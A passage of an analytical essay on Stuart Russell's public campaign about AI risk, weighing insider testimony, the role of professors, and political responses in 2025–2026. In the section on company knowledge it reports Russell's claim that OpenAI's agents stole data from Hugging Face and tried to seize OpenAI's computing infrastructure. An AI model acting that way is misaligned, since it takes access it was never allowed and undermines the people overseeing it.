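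After more than 1,100 company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, Russell could use their reputation to support his own case. When NDTV asked him that September whether people should believe Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, Russell said yes. He pointed out that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter saying much the same thing, that AI presents an enormous risk to humanity. He thought people should take them "literally, at face value".

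The letter is weaker evidence than Russell suggested, because an employee could sign it without thinking catastrophe was likely. It also partly reflected the opinion of Russell's own circle, since the signatories included Anca Dragan, his co-author on the off-switch paper. But his influence cannot explain why a thousand employees signed, and most of them had an obvious financial reason to want their companies to grow quickly.

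Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of his own beliefs than a signature would be, but it is weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he gave this probability for the next ten years and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

Russell also relied on insiders elsewhere that year. In New Delhi, he passed on engineers' private estimates of the risk and told an interviewer that the head of every major AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because investors would fire him. Some had said so publicly and others privately, Lrytas reported. According to NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell said in November that the heads of five companies, including Meta, put the chance of extinction at 10% to 50% if they succeed.

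The court had kept second-hand estimates like these from the jury. Reporters can print them, and the public ones are fairly easy to check, but the private ones depend on Russell's memory and on how typical his contacts are. Engineers who fear a disaster are more likely than unworried colleagues to seek out a professor famous for warning about one.

Russell's position differed from the companies'. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Musk agreed with its general aim. Russell compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that companies could cross only after demonstrating that a system was safe, and said of Amodei that this was "really what he's asking for". Amodei's main proposals were outside evaluators working within companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global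 cooperation, so Russell seems to have read the essay as stricter than it was. By contrast, he had described the 2023 pause letter more mildly than many readers did.

### What the companies know

The best-informed witnesses now work for companies because companies build the most advanced systems. According to Stanford's annual AI Index report, universities released most of the significant machine learning models until 2014. By 2024, nearly 90% of notable models came from industry. Russell began his public campaign at about the time professors were losing their lead in building the technology.

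The main reason is probably cost. The AI Index estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $78 million, nearly four times the total of Open Philanthropy's published grants to CHAI and related work over six years. Academics can still study the models that companies release and examine the inner workings of open ones. But they usually can't observe the training of the strongest models or test them before the company has decided what to disclose.

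Companies also hold most of the information about accidents. Russell told NDTV that OpenAI's agents had stolen information from Hugging Face and tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He can explain why a system might do this, but he learned what happened from other people's reports, and establishing the details probably required OpenAI's records. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. This could make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to publish, although officials will still see more than professors do.

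### What professors still offer

Professors can criticise a company without asking their employer's permission. Altman's testimony in the Musk trial showed how hard it is for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). A company head who warns about AI while raising money to build it always faces this difficulty. Russell's donors and his fee from Musk's lawyers raise questions about him too, but he is not building the technology he fears.

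Independence does not make a professor reliable on every subject. In his November interview, Russell suggested that a superintelligent system might "turn off the sun for a few days" and that everyone would die in about 72 hours as the Earth froze into a ball of nitrogen and oxygen. The Earth loses roughly 240 watts of heat per square metre to space. Without sunlight, that loss would cool the atmosphere by about 2°C a day on average, even if the oceans and the ground gave up no heat, so three dark days would be far too short to freeze the air. Russell's argument about control does not depend on this scenario, but his Berkeley title makes the scenario seem more credible than it is.

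Teaching gives professors a slower kind of influence. Universities in 135 countries use Russell and Norvig's textbook, so many of the engineers now building advanced AI presumably learned from it. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, Russell told an Estonian interviewer that the 2020 edition already described the foundations of today's language models, including how to train them on huge amounts of text. The interviewer asked whether he regretted not making safety and ethics part of the book's foundations by 2010, and Russell suggested 1994 instead. He thought computer scientists had long neglected ethics because they saw their programs as harmless things on a screen.

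Professors can also lead public bodies that would look less impartial under a company executive. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. Russell's association, IASEAI, held a conference with UNESCO in Paris in February 2026. The Straits Times reported that he told the audience it was "our job to inform and mobilise this public opinion".

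That is a campaigner's job, so Russell is easier to portray as an advocate than Bengio is when he summarises evidence. But the judge in the Musk case counted the founding of IASEAI as part of Russell's relevant experience. His reputation helped him create the association, which then added to his standing as an expert.

### Politicians who were not persuaded

Support from professors, laureates and employees did not guarantee that politicians would act. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported California's AI safety bill SB 1047, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of whether their uses were risky. The veto did not necessarily mean that he rejected the supporters'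 warning, since he asked Li and others for advice and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

National leaders have been more dismissive. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Hinton briefed members of Congress in 2026, but that September Russell told NDTV he was disappointed that President Trump regarded AI's risks as a hoax and that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. Russell said that companies warn governments that their plans may kill everyone, and that governments respond by offering tax breaks and data centres.

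Politicians can have reasons for not regulating AI that another famous signatory would not change. Some fear that regulation would let China win the race to build advanced AI, and others want investment. At the February summit in New Delhi, India's technology minister said the country expected more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years. The three previous summits had produced only voluntary agreements by companies, according to Lrytas.

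Russell answers the worry about China by saying that countries have cooperated against shared dangers before, as when they banned the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The ban shows that rivals can agree, but manufacturers could switch to other refrigerants at a tolerable cost. Russell himself told the Senate in 2023 that AGI could be worth about $14 quadrillion. He would probably say that the substitute is provably safe AI, but nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable version.
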